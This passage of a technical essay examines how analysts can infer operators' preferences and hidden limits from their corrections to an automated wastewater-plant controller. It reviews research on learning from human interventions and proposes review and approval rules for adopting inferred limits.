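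This last step is open to dispute. The sensible explanation may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest way to generate that behaviour may be to describe what people want and how they plan for it. If so, the fixed rule would have to contain the sensible explanation and would be slightly longer. A similar argument would seem to show that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which many people would find hard to accept.

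The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss because it is only slightly longer than the sensible one. A strict preference for the shortest program would still rule it out. But if the two minus signs add two bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, the sensible explanation starts out only four times as probable. That ratio also depends on the programming language, and observing more behaviour cannot increase it.

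In practice, an engineer can reject the reversed explanation by assuming that operators are not trying to ruin the plant. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which is that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour. Reddy and colleagues supply one by giving people tasks with known goals. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann in support of their own finding that estimating beliefs and rewards together works badly.

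Less extreme alternatives are a bigger problem for a plant. Suppose B always runs the tank at 1.5, knows exactly how it behaves, and has been nervous about low oxygen since a bad night ten years ago. One engineer might say B gives safety more weight than the controller's objective does, so the controller should use 1.5. Another might say B agrees with the objective's weighting but overreacts to one memory, so the controller should stay at 1.2. Both accounts fit everything B does. B's own explanation would help, but someone still has to decide whether to treat the extra caution as a preference to respect or an error to correct.

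## Using the timing of corrections and their absence

Operator B raised the aeration tank's oxygen setpoint from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/L at 18:58. The new setpoint is evidence of how much oxygen B wanted, and the timing is evidence of how much ammonia B would tolerate before acting. Suppose ammonia had risen from 3.3 to 4.1 mg/L over the previous hour. If B was watching throughout, B accepted the controller's setpoint of 1.2 mg/L until ammonia reached about 4.1. An operator who made the same change when ammonia was at 3.4 would be more cautious.

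An alarm makes the time of a correction harder to interpret. The high ammonia alarm sounded at 18:52, six minutes before B acted. If the alarm made B look at the screen, the time mostly reflects the alarm threshold an engineer chose, and B might have acted at 3.6 if B had seen the reading. A correction that comes before any alarm is better evidence of the operator's own threshold.

Operators may also act on a forecast. In the driving experiments by Cai and colleagues, the screen showed where the simulated car was heading, and the supervisor stepped in if the predicted path ended badly. B may similarly have been content with 4.1 but not with the 5 that the trend suggested.

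### Treating uncorrected behaviour as good enough

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive using both a supervisor's takeovers and the stretches of driving between them. They assume that the supervisor considers some combinations of situation and action good enough, leaves the car alone while it stays within them, and takes over as soon as it goes outside them, so the car doesn't have to drive as the supervisor would.

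Each takeover divides the recording into parts, and the method looks for a cost function that fits all of them:

| Part of the recording | Label | What the cost function should do |
|---|---|---|
| The car's driving, except just before the takeover | Good enough | Give it a cost at or below a threshold |
| The car's last few steps before the takeover | Bad | Give it a cost above the threshold |
| The supervisor's driving | To be imitated | Give it a lower cost than any other action in that situation |

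The car then always picks the action with the lowest cost. After each drive, the method adds the new recording to the old ones and refits the cost function.

Spencer and colleagues show that a car that learns only from the supervisor's driving can become perfect at recovering from trouble and still keep getting into it, because its training doesn't reward staying out. They also prove that, under the theory's assumptions, a car can learn to stay within the good-enough region from only the use of an emergency stop button. The emergency stop result is relevant to plants where operators can object only by switching the controller off.

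On the real car, the researchers counted how many samples each method needed before the car consistently got round a sharp right turn without a collision:

| Method | Samples from the supervisor | All samples | Jerkiness of the final driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers and uncorrected driving | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Using the uncorrected driving made this car drive more smoothly, but it sped up learning only in simulation. The car that learned only from takeovers weaved from side to side, probably because most of its data came from abrupt corrections. A plant controller that learned only from corrections would have a similar problem, since most of its data would come from times when the plant was running badly.

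The analyst has to decide how much of the time before a correction to label as bad. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15 steps, which is how far ahead the car planned. At the tank, suppose ammonia was 3.3 an hour before B's correction and 3.9 ten minutes before. Labelling the last ten minutes as bad implies that B accepts ammonia up to 3.9, while labelling the last hour as bad lowers this to 3.3. The analyst should therefore report the window used to infer a threshold along with the threshold itself.

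A setpoint that is good enough to leave alone can also be some way from the one the operator wants. Suppose B's ammonia weight θ is 25.6, so B's ideal setpoint is 1.6, but B makes a correction only if it improves the cost J by at least 1. B will then leave any setpoint between about 1.25 and 2.05 alone. If B makes no corrections during an evening at 1.3, we can infer that B finds 1.3 acceptable, but not that B prefers it.

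The method also depends on how readily and consistently the supervisor intervenes. In simulation, the car learned inefficiently from a supervisor who took over too readily, because it rarely got into enough trouble to learn from. A very passive supervisor gave it too little feedback. In a separate racing game, the simulated supervisor judged similar-looking situations differently, and the car's performance stopped improving early. Operators on different shifts may also have different thresholds for intervening, so an analyst who pools the hours in which they made no corrections could label the same setpoint both good and bad.

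### Modelling whether and how a person intervenes

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the sharp boundary between good enough and bad with a probability. In their model, people intervene when their own action would be enough of an improvement on what they expect the robot to do:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(own action) − Q(expected robot action) − c)

Q is the value of an action and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives a 50% chance of intervening when the improvement equals the effort. If the person intervenes, the Boltzmann model describes which action they choose. The full formula averages over all the actions they might choose.

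For the tank, the improvement is the reduction in J under B's own weights. Suppose B would enter the ideal setpoint, the effort is equivalent to 1 unit of J, and B's judgement of the improvement varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. If B looks at the screen and expects the controller to stay at 1.2, the chances are:

| B's ammonia weight θ | B's ideal setpoint | Improvement over 1.2 | Chance that B intervenes |
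|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1.20 mg/L | 0 | 2% |
| 19.2 | 1.39 mg/L | 0.29 | 8% |
| 25.6 | 1.60 mg/L | 1.33 | 75% |

If B looks and does nothing, this favours a θ of 14.4 over 25.6 by about 4 to 1. It hardly distinguishes 14.4 from 19.2, because an operator with either weight would rarely find a correction worth the effort.

B's expectations of the controller can matter as much as B's preferences. Suppose θ is 25.6, but B expects the controller to raise the setpoint from 1.2 to 1.5 by itself at the next calculation. The improvement from intervening is then only 0.07, and the chance that B intervenes falls from 75% to 3%, even though B dislikes 1.2 just as much as before.

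Korkmaz and Bıyık estimate these expectations from the data. They train one neural network to represent what the person would do and another to represent what the person thinks the robot will do. They adjust both until the model predicts when people intervened and when they didn't, then keep only the first network to run the robot.

With this method, a robot arm supervised by a real person learned to put an octagonal block through a tight-fitting hole. It succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts, while arms trained with the other methods improved little. The method also did best, or tied for best, in four simulated tasks, but it had an advantage there because the simulated people intervened according to the formula it assumes.

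A study with ten people was a better test of the formula. They intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model was better at predicting when they would intervene than either a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a rule that always predicted no intervention.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. They also assume that people can accurately predict what the robot will do. Participants in the study had watched three of its attempts beforehand, but an operator who is new to the panel, or whose controller recently received a software update, may predict much less accurately.

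### When people corrected a robot arm

The largest dataset on timing here comes from *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026). In an earlier study, 120 participants each supervised a robot arm as it tried to insert 64 blocks into holes of matching shape and colour, and they could grab and move the arm at any time. The researchers told them the robot was learning from their corrections and they would earn a bonus for successful trials. In fact, the robot followed planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and everyone received the full bonus.

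This produced 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. Wang and colleagues used the first correction in each episode to examine whether they could predict its timing and whether the timing helped identify where the block should go.

To predict the timing, they trained a neural network on seven features of the robot's movement, including how directly it was heading for the hole, how steady its direction was, and how clearly its movement showed where it was going. They compared this with a baseline that used only path efficiency, the feature usually found in Boltzmann models of corrections. Across 200 random splits of the data, the seven-feature network better predicted both whether and when people would intervene. Its advantage in timing appeared only when the data included corrections from the last 30% of the path.

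Efficiency still mattered, since removing it made most of the predictions worse. Removing any other single feature had little or moderate effect, and removing the distance to the hole improved most of the predictions. People therefore seem to have responded to several aspects of the movement, so a model that explains every correction by only one of them will get some of the timing wrong.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that people's decisions depend on the robot's earlier movements as well as its current state. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the baseline also had access to the earlier movements and differed only in using one feature instead of seven.

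The study compared three models for inferring the correct hole. The first used only the position and direction of the person's hand, the second used only the timing of the correction, and the third used both. For example, if someone grabs the arm just after it turns away from the blue hole, the timing suggests that the block belongs in the blue hole.

| Information about the hand | Corrections included | Did adding the timing help? |
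|---|---|---|
| Where the person took hold of the arm, and the initial direction | Those in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path | Yes |
| Where the person took hold of the arm, and the initial direction | All, including the latest | No, it made the estimate worse |
| Where the person let go of the arm | Any of these sets | No |

The timing was useful only while the person's intention was still unclear. People usually let go of the arm very close to the right hole, so the completed correction already showed which hole they intended. Many waited to take hold of the arm until it had almost finished, when their hands would already be close to the hole.

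Once B has typed 1.6, we know which setpoint B wants, so the timing of the correction is unlikely to tell us much more about that. Timing could help earlier, while B is still pressing the "raise" key. It may also help explain why B wanted 1.6, because a typed setpoint doesn't show the reason for it the way a hole shows where a block belongs. Wang and colleagues suggest that timing may be more useful in complex tasks of this kind, but they haven't tested it.

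Timing also depends on how competent people think the machine is. Wang and colleagues report that participants in their earlier study intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. If corrections come earlier after engineers improve a controller, operators may expect more of it rather than care more about ammonia.

### When the cause lies hours before the correction

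On a moving car, the mistake is usually a second or two before the takeover. In a plant it can be hours earlier. Suppose the ammonia analyser is at the plant's outlet, two hours downstream of the tank:

| Time | What happens | Oxygen setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Power becomes expensive and the controller reduces the oxygen | 0.8 mg/L |
| 16:00 | Power becomes cheaper and the controller increases the oxygen | 1.2 mg/L |
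| 16:00 | Water treated at 0.8 starts to reach the analyser | 1.2 mg/L |
| 17:30 | B notices the high ammonia and increases the oxygen | 1.6 mg/L |

If the analyst labels the last 30 minutes before the correction as bad and everything earlier as acceptable, the method will learn that 1.2 is bad and 0.8 is acceptable, the opposite of what B's behaviour suggests. The analyst should instead subtract the two-hour delay and label the setpoint of 0.8 between 15:00 and 15:30 as bad.

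The high ammonia had also been on the screen for an hour and a half before B reacted. B may have been elsewhere, waited to see whether it would pass, or tolerated it for that long. An analyst can measure the process delay by changing the oxygen and timing the response at the analyser. The operator's delay is harder to measure, but the usual time between an alarm and the first action gives a rough estimate. Neither delay is constant, because water moves through the plant faster during a storm and operators react more slowly when several alarms sound at once. It is safer to repeat the analysis with a range of delays and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

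### How much silence is worth

Suppose an operator who sees an objectionable setpoint corrects it with probability 0.8 and never corrects an acceptable one. If the operator looks at the tank in a fraction a of hours, the chance of a correction in any hour is 0.8a. The chance of eight silent hours despite an objectionable setpoint is therefore

P(silence) = (1 − 0.8a)⁸

If the analyst initially thinks the setpoint is as likely to be objectionable as acceptable, the results are:

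| Hours in which the operator looks | Chance of eight silent hours if the setpoint is objectionable | Chance that it is objectionable, given the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000003 | Almost zero |
| 30% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.72 | 42% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |

Eight hours without a correction are good evidence that the setpoint is acceptable if the operator checks it in 30% of hours, but almost no evidence if the operator checks it in only 5%. The chance of seeing no correction to an unacceptable setpoint falls below 0.05 after 11 hours in the first case and 74 hours in the second.

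The formula assumes that looking in one hour doesn't affect the chance of looking in the next, and that the operator makes a fresh decision each time. Neither is very realistic. An operator who has decided to put up with a setpoint at 10:00 will probably make the same decision at 11:00. Operators also tend to be busy for hours at a time. Both make silence less informative, even if the operator still looks in 30% of hours on average:

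| How the operator looks and decides | Chance of eight silent hours if the setpoint is objectionable |
|---|---|
| Looks and decides independently each hour | 0.11 |
| Looks independently each hour, but keeps to the first decision | 0.25 |
| Looks every hour on 30% of shifts and never on the others | 0.70 |

Under the last pattern, the absence of a correction is evidence about as weak as it would be if the operator looked in 5% of hours, chosen independently. The analyst therefore needs to know when the operator was looking, not just how often.

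Control systems may already record some of this information. If B changed a pump setting on the aeration screen at 15:10 and left the oxygen at 1.2, B very probably saw the oxygen setpoint. Under the assumptions above, that single look is 5 to 1 evidence that 1.2 is acceptable. An hour B spent dealing with a fault elsewhere is not evidence for either explanation. Logs of which screens were open are also useful, although a screen can be open with nobody in front of it.

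### Building controllers that treat silence as comfort

Some building controllers count every hour without an override as a success. *Adaptive thermostat preference learning using behaviour nudging and multi-armed bandits* (2026) describes a trial of this idea in an academic building in Ottawa. The trial used a multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, mostly picking the best so far but sometimes trying others. BrainBox AI, whose founder co-wrote the paper, says in *Comfort speaks in more than one way* that the program makes small changes to the temperature and checks whether anyone reacts. It "wins" if it uses less energy without prompting an override, and "loses" if someone overrides it.

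The trial cut energy use by up to 12.7% in one zone, where people accepted slightly lower winter temperatures. In another, people preferred warmer conditions, and the program kept the temperature higher. The program therefore responded to differences between people, at least where they used the thermostat.

A program like this can go wrong when nobody is there to object. If people are in the room only 5% of the time, with the same 0.8 chance of a correction when they are, a temperature that everyone dislikes would still "win" in 96% of hours. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and de Nijs, 2025) simulates a heating and cooling controller whose inputs include occupancy. The controller records an override as 1 for switching the system on or −1 for switching it off, and no override as 0. With occupancy as an input, it can learn to treat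 a 0 from an empty room differently from a 0 with someone present.

Knowing when people are present doesn't solve the whole problem, because they may be uncomfortable and still do nothing. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) randomly encouraged households to turn on a feature that reduced air conditioning when electricity was most expensive. The feature made homes warmer than people preferred, mainly for those usually at home during the day, yet they seldom overrode it when uncomfortable. Liang and colleagues also cite studies in which 15–28% of occupants were dissatisfied with indoor conditions even though they controlled the setpoint.

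The 0.8 in the calculation may therefore be far too high for a home. If uncomfortable people override the thermostat in only 10% of hours, the probability of eight hours without an override is 0.43, even if they never leave the room. Operators are paid to intervene, so their figure should be higher, but a plant would have to measure it. One way is to find past hours that the operators later called unacceptable and, among those when someone was at the panel, count how many included a correction.

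A controller that saves energy until somebody objects will settle at the edge of what people tolerate, even if they are paying perfect attention. With a θ of 25.6 and an effort of 1, B would tolerate any setpoint down to 1.25, so a controller that treated silence as approval would run the tank at 1.25, although B's ideal is 1.6. Corrections in both directions would give a better estimate of that ideal. If past records show that B raises setpoints below about 1.25 and lowers those above about 2.05, the midpoint is 1.65, which is close to 1.6.

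## Checking an inferred objective and putting it into the controller

Suppose the evidence now points to a hidden lower limit of 1.5 mg/L on the aeration tank's oxygen setpoint. Operator B holds 1.5 when power is expensive, as the price test predicts for a limit, and laboratory samples agree with the controller's ammonia model. But the analyst chose this limit because it fits the corrections, so that fit doesn't test whether the limit is real.

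A sensible order is to predict corrections not used in the fitting, compare the predictions with those of simple rules, run the revised controller without letting it act, and then ask the operators. The operators come last because hearing the analyst's theory may change how they correct the controller.

### Predicting corrections held back from fitting

The held-back corrections should be the most recent ones. Corrections come in runs, so a random split could put half of one stormy week in the fitting data and the other half in the test. The test would then be easier than predicting next month's corrections.

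Suppose the analyst fits the limit to corrections made through the end of August and holds back six evenings in September. Operator B was on shift for the first five evenings and operator C for the sixth, and they made a fresh decision each evening.

| Energy price | Controller's proposal | Setpoint after any correction | Limit of 1.5 | θ = 22.5 | Same as previous evening | Always 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
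| 10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 14.4 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| 3.6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 22.5 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| **Average error** | 0.36 | – | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The higher ammonia weight, θ = 22.5, performs barely better than leaving the controller alone and worse than both simple rules. If the table had left out those rules, an analyst comparing only different weights might have taken 0.35 for a small improvement.

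The limit and the rule "always 1.5" make the same predictions on the four evenings with a correction. They differ only on the two evenings of cheap power, when B accepted 1.70 and 2.00. Someone who enters 1.5 out of habit would not have accepted those values. The test therefore has to include evenings when an operator was watching and changed nothing. Two such evenings are very few, so it would be better to wait for more evenings of cheap power before relying on the result.

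A good average can hide a poor result for some operators. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) reports that its decision support reduced regret, the extra cost of not choosing the best action, by 43.6%. It cautions that one plant, Agtrup, drove that figure, and recommends looking at each plant separately. The same applies to shifts. Here the limit predicts B almost perfectly, but a single evening provides little evidence about C.

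### What Dow's planners were trying to achieve

The closest industrial example of these checks comes from *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Dow plant that makes eight products on one unit in a fixed order. Planners decide how many batches of each product to make before moving to the next, and revise the plan regularly as orders arrive. The researchers knew the plant's constraints, such as storage limits and the longest permitted run of one product, but not how the planners balanced their aims.

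The researchers first asked a planner what mattered, and turned the answers into seven possible costs. One was the cost of holding stock. Four were for stock above or below a preferred range, at the start and at the end of each product's run. The other two were for production cycles of unusual length and for gaps in production. The researchers assumed that the planners minimized a weighted sum of these costs, and tried to find the weights.

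The method, inverse optimization, treats each decision as the solution of an optimization problem with known constraints and an unknown objective. For any set of objective weights, it calculates how much more the planner's plan cost than the cheapest permitted plan, then searches for the weights that minimize the total excess. For B's change from 1.2 to 1.6 at an energy price of 10, the excess is 1.0 if θ is 14.4, 0.29 if θ is 19.2 and zero if θ is 25.6. If all the weights were zero, every plan would have zero excess, so the method has to exclude that case.

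There are far too many possible plans to check them all, so the method estimates the weights and finds the best plan under those weights for each historical case. Wherever that plan beats the planner's by more than the current estimate allows, the method adds a comparison between the two. It then re-estimates the weights and repeats the process. All the models converged within 20 rounds, though training took from about 13 minutes for the model with five weights to almost 17 hours for the largest.

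Dow supplied 70 plans, each covering 200 time periods. The researchers fitted their models on 50 plans and tested them on 20, repeating this with five random splits. They compared predicted and actual stock levels, and show the errors in charts without listing the values. A model that minimized only holding costs predicted far too little stock. Adding the four stock-range costs improved accuracy, and adding cycle lengths and gaps improved it further. Letting the weights differ between four parts of the planning period and between products improved it again.

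The learned weight on holding costs was zero. Having too little stock mattered much more than having too much, and consistent cycle lengths also had a large weight. The researchers turned these and other results into 11 hypotheses, and an expert planner judged nine true and two false.

The planner agreed that nobody calculates holding costs when making a plan. The agreement is fairly impressive, because a textbook model would have started with those costs. It is not decisive, though, because the method favours solutions with few nonzero weights, and the penalties for excess stock may already have the same effect as holding costs.

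One rejected hypothesis was that planners trade production gaps against stock levels. The planner said that they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose. But the historical plans contained a few short gaps of unknown cause, and a very high weight on gaps would have made those plans impossible to explain. These few gaps had apparently pulled down a weight that should have been large, and the same could just as easily happen with an aeration tank's log.

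The other was that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a run than at the start. The model with time-varying weights gave the opposite order, which the planner accepted, so two of the 11 verdicts are about the same question.

### Agreement is weaker evidence than prediction

Many of the nine statements the planner agreed with were ones most planners would accept, such as that some products matter more than others. The list of objectives also came from an earlier interview, so a planner was likely to agree later that they were important.

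If a planner agrees with 95% of true hypotheses and 60% of plausible but false ones, agreement favours a hypothesis by only 1.6 to 1, while rejection counts against it by 8 to 1. The two rejections may therefore be the most useful part of the interview. Politeness and hindsight can't make a prediction look more accurate, because the planner made the decision before anyone proposed the explanation.

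The study could also have tested its predictions more rigorously. Its only baseline was the model with holding costs alone, and it did not check whether copying the previous plan would have done as well. Planners revise their plans on a rolling basis, so neighbouring plans may overlap, and a random split can put one plan in the fitting data and its near-duplicate in the test data. The study also treated several planners as one person.

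Dixit and colleagues learned from whole plans, which the planners had made themselves. In a plant with an automatic controller, the controller makes most of the recorded decisions. If B changes 1.2 to 1.6 in one hour out of 20 and the analyst applies this method to all 20 hours, the estimated θ is 14.8. B's correction implies 25.6, but the estimate is close to the controller's own 14.4, so the method would mostly recover the objective that an engineer had written. An analyst working with corrections has to separate the operator's decisions from the controller's first.

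Whole plans are also easier to interpret because they show many trade-offs at once, but their later periods were less reliable. Planners told the researchers that they put less effort into those periods because they would revise them anyway, and the predictions there were worse.

A companion method, presented in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), can learn rules of thumb as well as weights. It learns a reward for following each candidate rule, such as starting a second machine only when the first reaches a certain production rate. Learning both gave better predictions than learning weights alone in shift assignment, product planning and delivery routing. An analyst could use the method to test "hold 1.5 when a mixer is out of service". But the reward makes the rule soft, so a suspected safety limit still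 belongs among the constraints.

### Running the revised controller without letting it act

In *shadow mode*, the revised controller calculates setpoints from live measurements while the existing controller continues to run the tank. Engineers can also run the revised controller on past records. Either way, they see what the new limit would have changed, including on evenings when nobody made a correction.

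Suppose energy costs 5 for 14 hours a day, 10 for six hours and 20 for four. The limit of 1.5 then raises the cost J by about 5% over the day, and 86% of the increase comes from the four most expensive hours. Much of the increase isn't new spending, because operators already hold the setpoint at 1.5 by hand.

A shadow run can also reveal conflicts with other limits. If an operator has clamped the blower at 70% and that supplies only enough air for 1.4 on a warm afternoon, a strict minimum of 1.5 leaves the controller with no permitted setpoint. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit the controller should relax.

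Shadow mode can't show whether the plant would run better, because the revised controller's proposals are never applied and it never has to respond to their effects. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* tested its system on real plants only in this mode, and acknowledges that the results support screening and advice but do not demonstrate a benefit from automatic control.

A simulator could estimate those consequences, but one that learned from plant records may have learned the wrong relationship. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* describes its what-if results as learned associations, because the data came from normal operation rather than experiments. For example, operators raise the oxygen when ammonia is high, so the two often rise together in the log. A simulator trained on that log might predict that raising the oxygen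 increases ammonia.

### Asking a question that operators can reject

Boder recommends that engineers designing a controller ask several shift operators how they run the unit by hand, which constraints they watch, and what they do when the unit nears one. The same conversation is a good way to check an inferred limit, if the question is specific enough that an operator could say the limit is wrong.

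The analyst should show B the expensive evening when the controller proposed 0.85 and ask which of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 would have been acceptable, and why. Asking whether it is important to keep enough oxygen in the tank is useless, because everyone will say yes. The analyst should ask each operator separately and accept "it depends" as an answer.

It also helps to include a made-up limit, such as 1.8, after warning everyone that some suggestions are wrong. If most operators also endorse 1.8, their agreement with 1.5 means little.

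Suppose B rejects 1.1 and 1.3 and explains that mixer 2 has been tripping since the summer. The air keeps solids from settling when the mixer stops. C gives the same reason but thinks 1.4 is enough. Their explanation changes what the plant should do with the inference, because the limit has a physical cause that engineers can check. The limit should last only as long as the mixer is unreliable, and repairing the mixer may be cheaper than running extra air.

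### Different rules for tightening and relaxing

A mistaken tightening usually wastes money, and an engineer can see the cost and reverse it. A mistaken relaxation can damage equipment or break a discharge permit before anyone notices. That difference justifies different rules:

| Inferred change | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter operating limit | Shift supervisor, after the checks | Until a fixed expiry date |
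| Looser limit, still within the design limit | Process engineer | Until the next review |
| Limit looser than the design limit | Engineers, through a formal design change | As the design change specifies |
| Different weight in the objective | Process engineer, because it can move the setpoint under any conditions | Until the next review |
| Trip, interlock or relief valve | Nobody, on the basis of corrections | – |

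For the tank, removing the limit of 1.5 would lower J by about 26 units a day, or 790 a month. If there is a 1% chance that the limit prevents damage equivalent to 100,000 units, the expected loss from removing it is 1,000. Even 99% confidence that operators no longer need the limit would therefore be a poor case for removing it automatically.

Protective systems should not take their settings from anything the controller has learned. They exist for rare events, such as a blower catching fire, and operators' everyday corrections contain almost no evidence about what should happen then. They also have to work when the controller is wrong.

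Tightening a limit can add risk, though. A cap on cooling water, for example, can keep a reactor from getting the cooling it needs. If a limit restricts something the plant uses to recover from an upset, any change to it should need an engineer's approval, whether it tightens or loosens the limit.

Expiry dates create a difficulty because letting a limit expire relaxes it. If the worst outcome is a higher bill or slightly worse product, the limit can lapse automatically and the controller can return to the design limit. If the operators have named a serious danger, the expiry date should trigger a review, and the limit should stay until an engineer decides. Someone at the plant must then be responsible for holding that review, or the expiry date will have no effect.

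### A controller that grows steadily more cautious

A drawback of these rules is that limits accumulate if tightening is easy and relaxing is hard. Suppose the analyst adopts one inferred limit a month and 20% of them are unnecessary. Without expiry dates, the controller will have about five unnecessary limits after two years. If each limit expires after three months and operators renew only the ones they need, it will have 0.6 on average. If they renew half of the unnecessary ones without thinking, the average rises to 1.2.

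Too many limits could eventually leave the controller with nothing to optimize. This happened to the refinery optimizer when operators clamped its limits, but here software would have done much of the clamping.

Inferred limits can also get tighter with each round of inference. Suppose the controller adopts 1.5, and B, seeing it run at the limit, adds a margin and enters 1.6. If the analyst treats 1.6 as a new hidden limit, the next margin may take it to 1.7. To prevent this, the analyst should record which limits came from earlier inferences and ask for a new reason before tightening them further.

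Some controllers make past practice a constraint from the start. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes a controller that finds the past situations most similar to the current one, averages the control actions that worked then, and keeps the new action close to that average. This is reasonable protection against a bad process model. But if operators have held the tank above 1.5 for a year because of a faulty mixer, the records will contain few successful examples below 1.5, and the controller will stay near 1.5 after the repair.

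Regular reviews of operator limits need not take long. At the Slovnaft refinery, Vargan and colleagues found that an average of only three limits needed investigating at any one time. A weekly review could cover the most expensive ones, starting with the reason given for each.

### When operators disagree or priorities change

B wants 1.5 and C wants 1.4. Adopting the stricter value for a month is an inexpensive way to avoid harm while engineers measure how much air keeps the solids moving. Always adopting the stricter value would be a bad rule, because the most cautious person would then set every limit. Suppose the tank needs 1.3, and five operators' estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be 1.42 on average. With ten operators and the same tank, it will be 1.45.

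Measurements can't settle a disagreement about weights, however, because they can't show how much a plant should pay to remove a little more ammonia. Averaging B's and C's weights would hide the disagreement behind a number that neither of them chose. The plant's managers are responsible for that trade-off and should make it openly.

Priorities can also change after the checks are complete. If a new discharge permit makes ammonia more important from a known date, the analyst should refit the weights using only corrections made after that date. Other changes have no obvious date, but continuing to predict operators' decisions after adoption can help reveal them. If nothing has changed, a model that has been right 90% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of getting five or fewer of the next ten decisions right.

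### Losing the evidence after adoption

Once the controller adopts the limit, it stops proposing 1.2 and B has nothing to correct. The log then looks the same whether the limit is still necessary or has become unnecessary.

Before the limit was adopted, it would have been easy to tell when the mixer had been repaired. If B corrected low setpoints on 80% of expensive evenings while the mixer was unreliable, the probability of five such evenings in a row without a correction would have been only 0.03% if nothing had changed. After adoption, someone has to notice that the limit is unnecessary and bother to lower it. If that happens on 5% of shifts, there is a 21% chance that the limit will still be in place 30 shifts after the repair.

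The controller should therefore keep calculating and storing what it would have proposed without the limit. At each review, an engineer can show operators some of these proposals and ask whether they would accept them now.

Where a small mistake is harmless, a plant can also get new evidence by changing the setpoint slightly, as BrainBox AI's thermostat program does. For the tank, a change to below 1.5 would be a relaxation, so it needs an engineer's approval and someone to watch the solids.

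### Field trials

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published field trial in which a controller on a live plant learned from operators' limit changes. Vargan and colleagues' tool is in use at a refinery, but it does not infer why operators changed their limits. Lin and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to a stirred tank reactor and a bioreactor, with controllers rather than operators as the experts.

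The nearest thing to a plant trial comes from car-parts manufacturing. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe reinforcement learning controllers that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run in several factories since 2023. The system manages more than 200 pairs of process models and control policies on ten production lines. It trains several candidate policies, tests them on past production runs and deploys the one with the highest score:

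score = 0.3·R + 0.2·C − 0.5·|Δ|

R is the reward the policy earns, C measures how comfortably the product stays within its specification, and Δ is the average difference between the policy's setpoints and those the factory used. The last term is meant to keep operators' trust. Gu and colleagues chose the three weights using one factory's records of which policies operators had accepted.

In a six-month test at one factory, Gu and colleagues removed the trust term, and operators overrode 23% of the deployed policies even though these had passed every accuracy and quality check. This supports the idea that a policy can score well and still be unacceptable to operators. But the test covered only 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number. Gu and colleagues also don't report how many policies operators overrode with the term in place, so the size of its effect is unknown.

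As written, the term averages the differences before removing their sign, so a policy that is too high half the time and too low by the same amount the other half gets no penalty. The term also favours existing practice, whether or not that practice is sensible.

The company reports that the policies kept products 10–25% more comfortably within specification than well-tuned conventional controllers did, with no safety incidents. A conventional controller runs in parallel and takes over if an operator overrides the policy. The same arrangement would suit an inferred limit, since operators could return to the old controller at once. The trial leaves the main question open because the system learned whether operators accepted a whole policy, but not what they were protecting when they changed a limit.

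### The decision on the 1.5 mg/L limit

The engineers at the invented plant now have enough to decide. Their record would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Raise the oxygen lower limit from 0.5 to 1.5 mg/L |
| Reason | Air keeps solids moving while mixer 2 is unreliable |
| Other explanations | A higher ammonia weight fails the price test, laboratory samples support the ammonia model, and B accepts 1.70 and 2.00 when power is cheap |
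| Held-back evenings | Average error 0.03 mg/L, against 0.15 for "always 1.5"; only six evenings |
| Shadow run | Adds about 5% to J; conflicts with the blower clamp on warm afternoons |
| Operators | B rejects anything below 1.5; C would accept 1.4 |
| Decision | Adopt 1.5 provisionally from 1 October; the blower clamp takes priority, with an alert to the operator |
| Unchanged | Design limit of 0.5, objective weights and all protective systems |
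| Review | 31 October, or when mixer 2 returns to service if that is sooner |
| Before the review | Measure settling at 1.4 and 1.5, and store the proposals the controller would make without the limit |
| Responsible | Process engineer, who must approve any relaxation |

If the maintenance team repairs the mixer on 20 October, the engineer can restore the lower limit of 0.5 that day and watch what B does on the next few expensive evenings. If B still raises the setpoint to 1.5 with the mixer running normally, the mixer was not the whole reason, and the engineer should ask B again.
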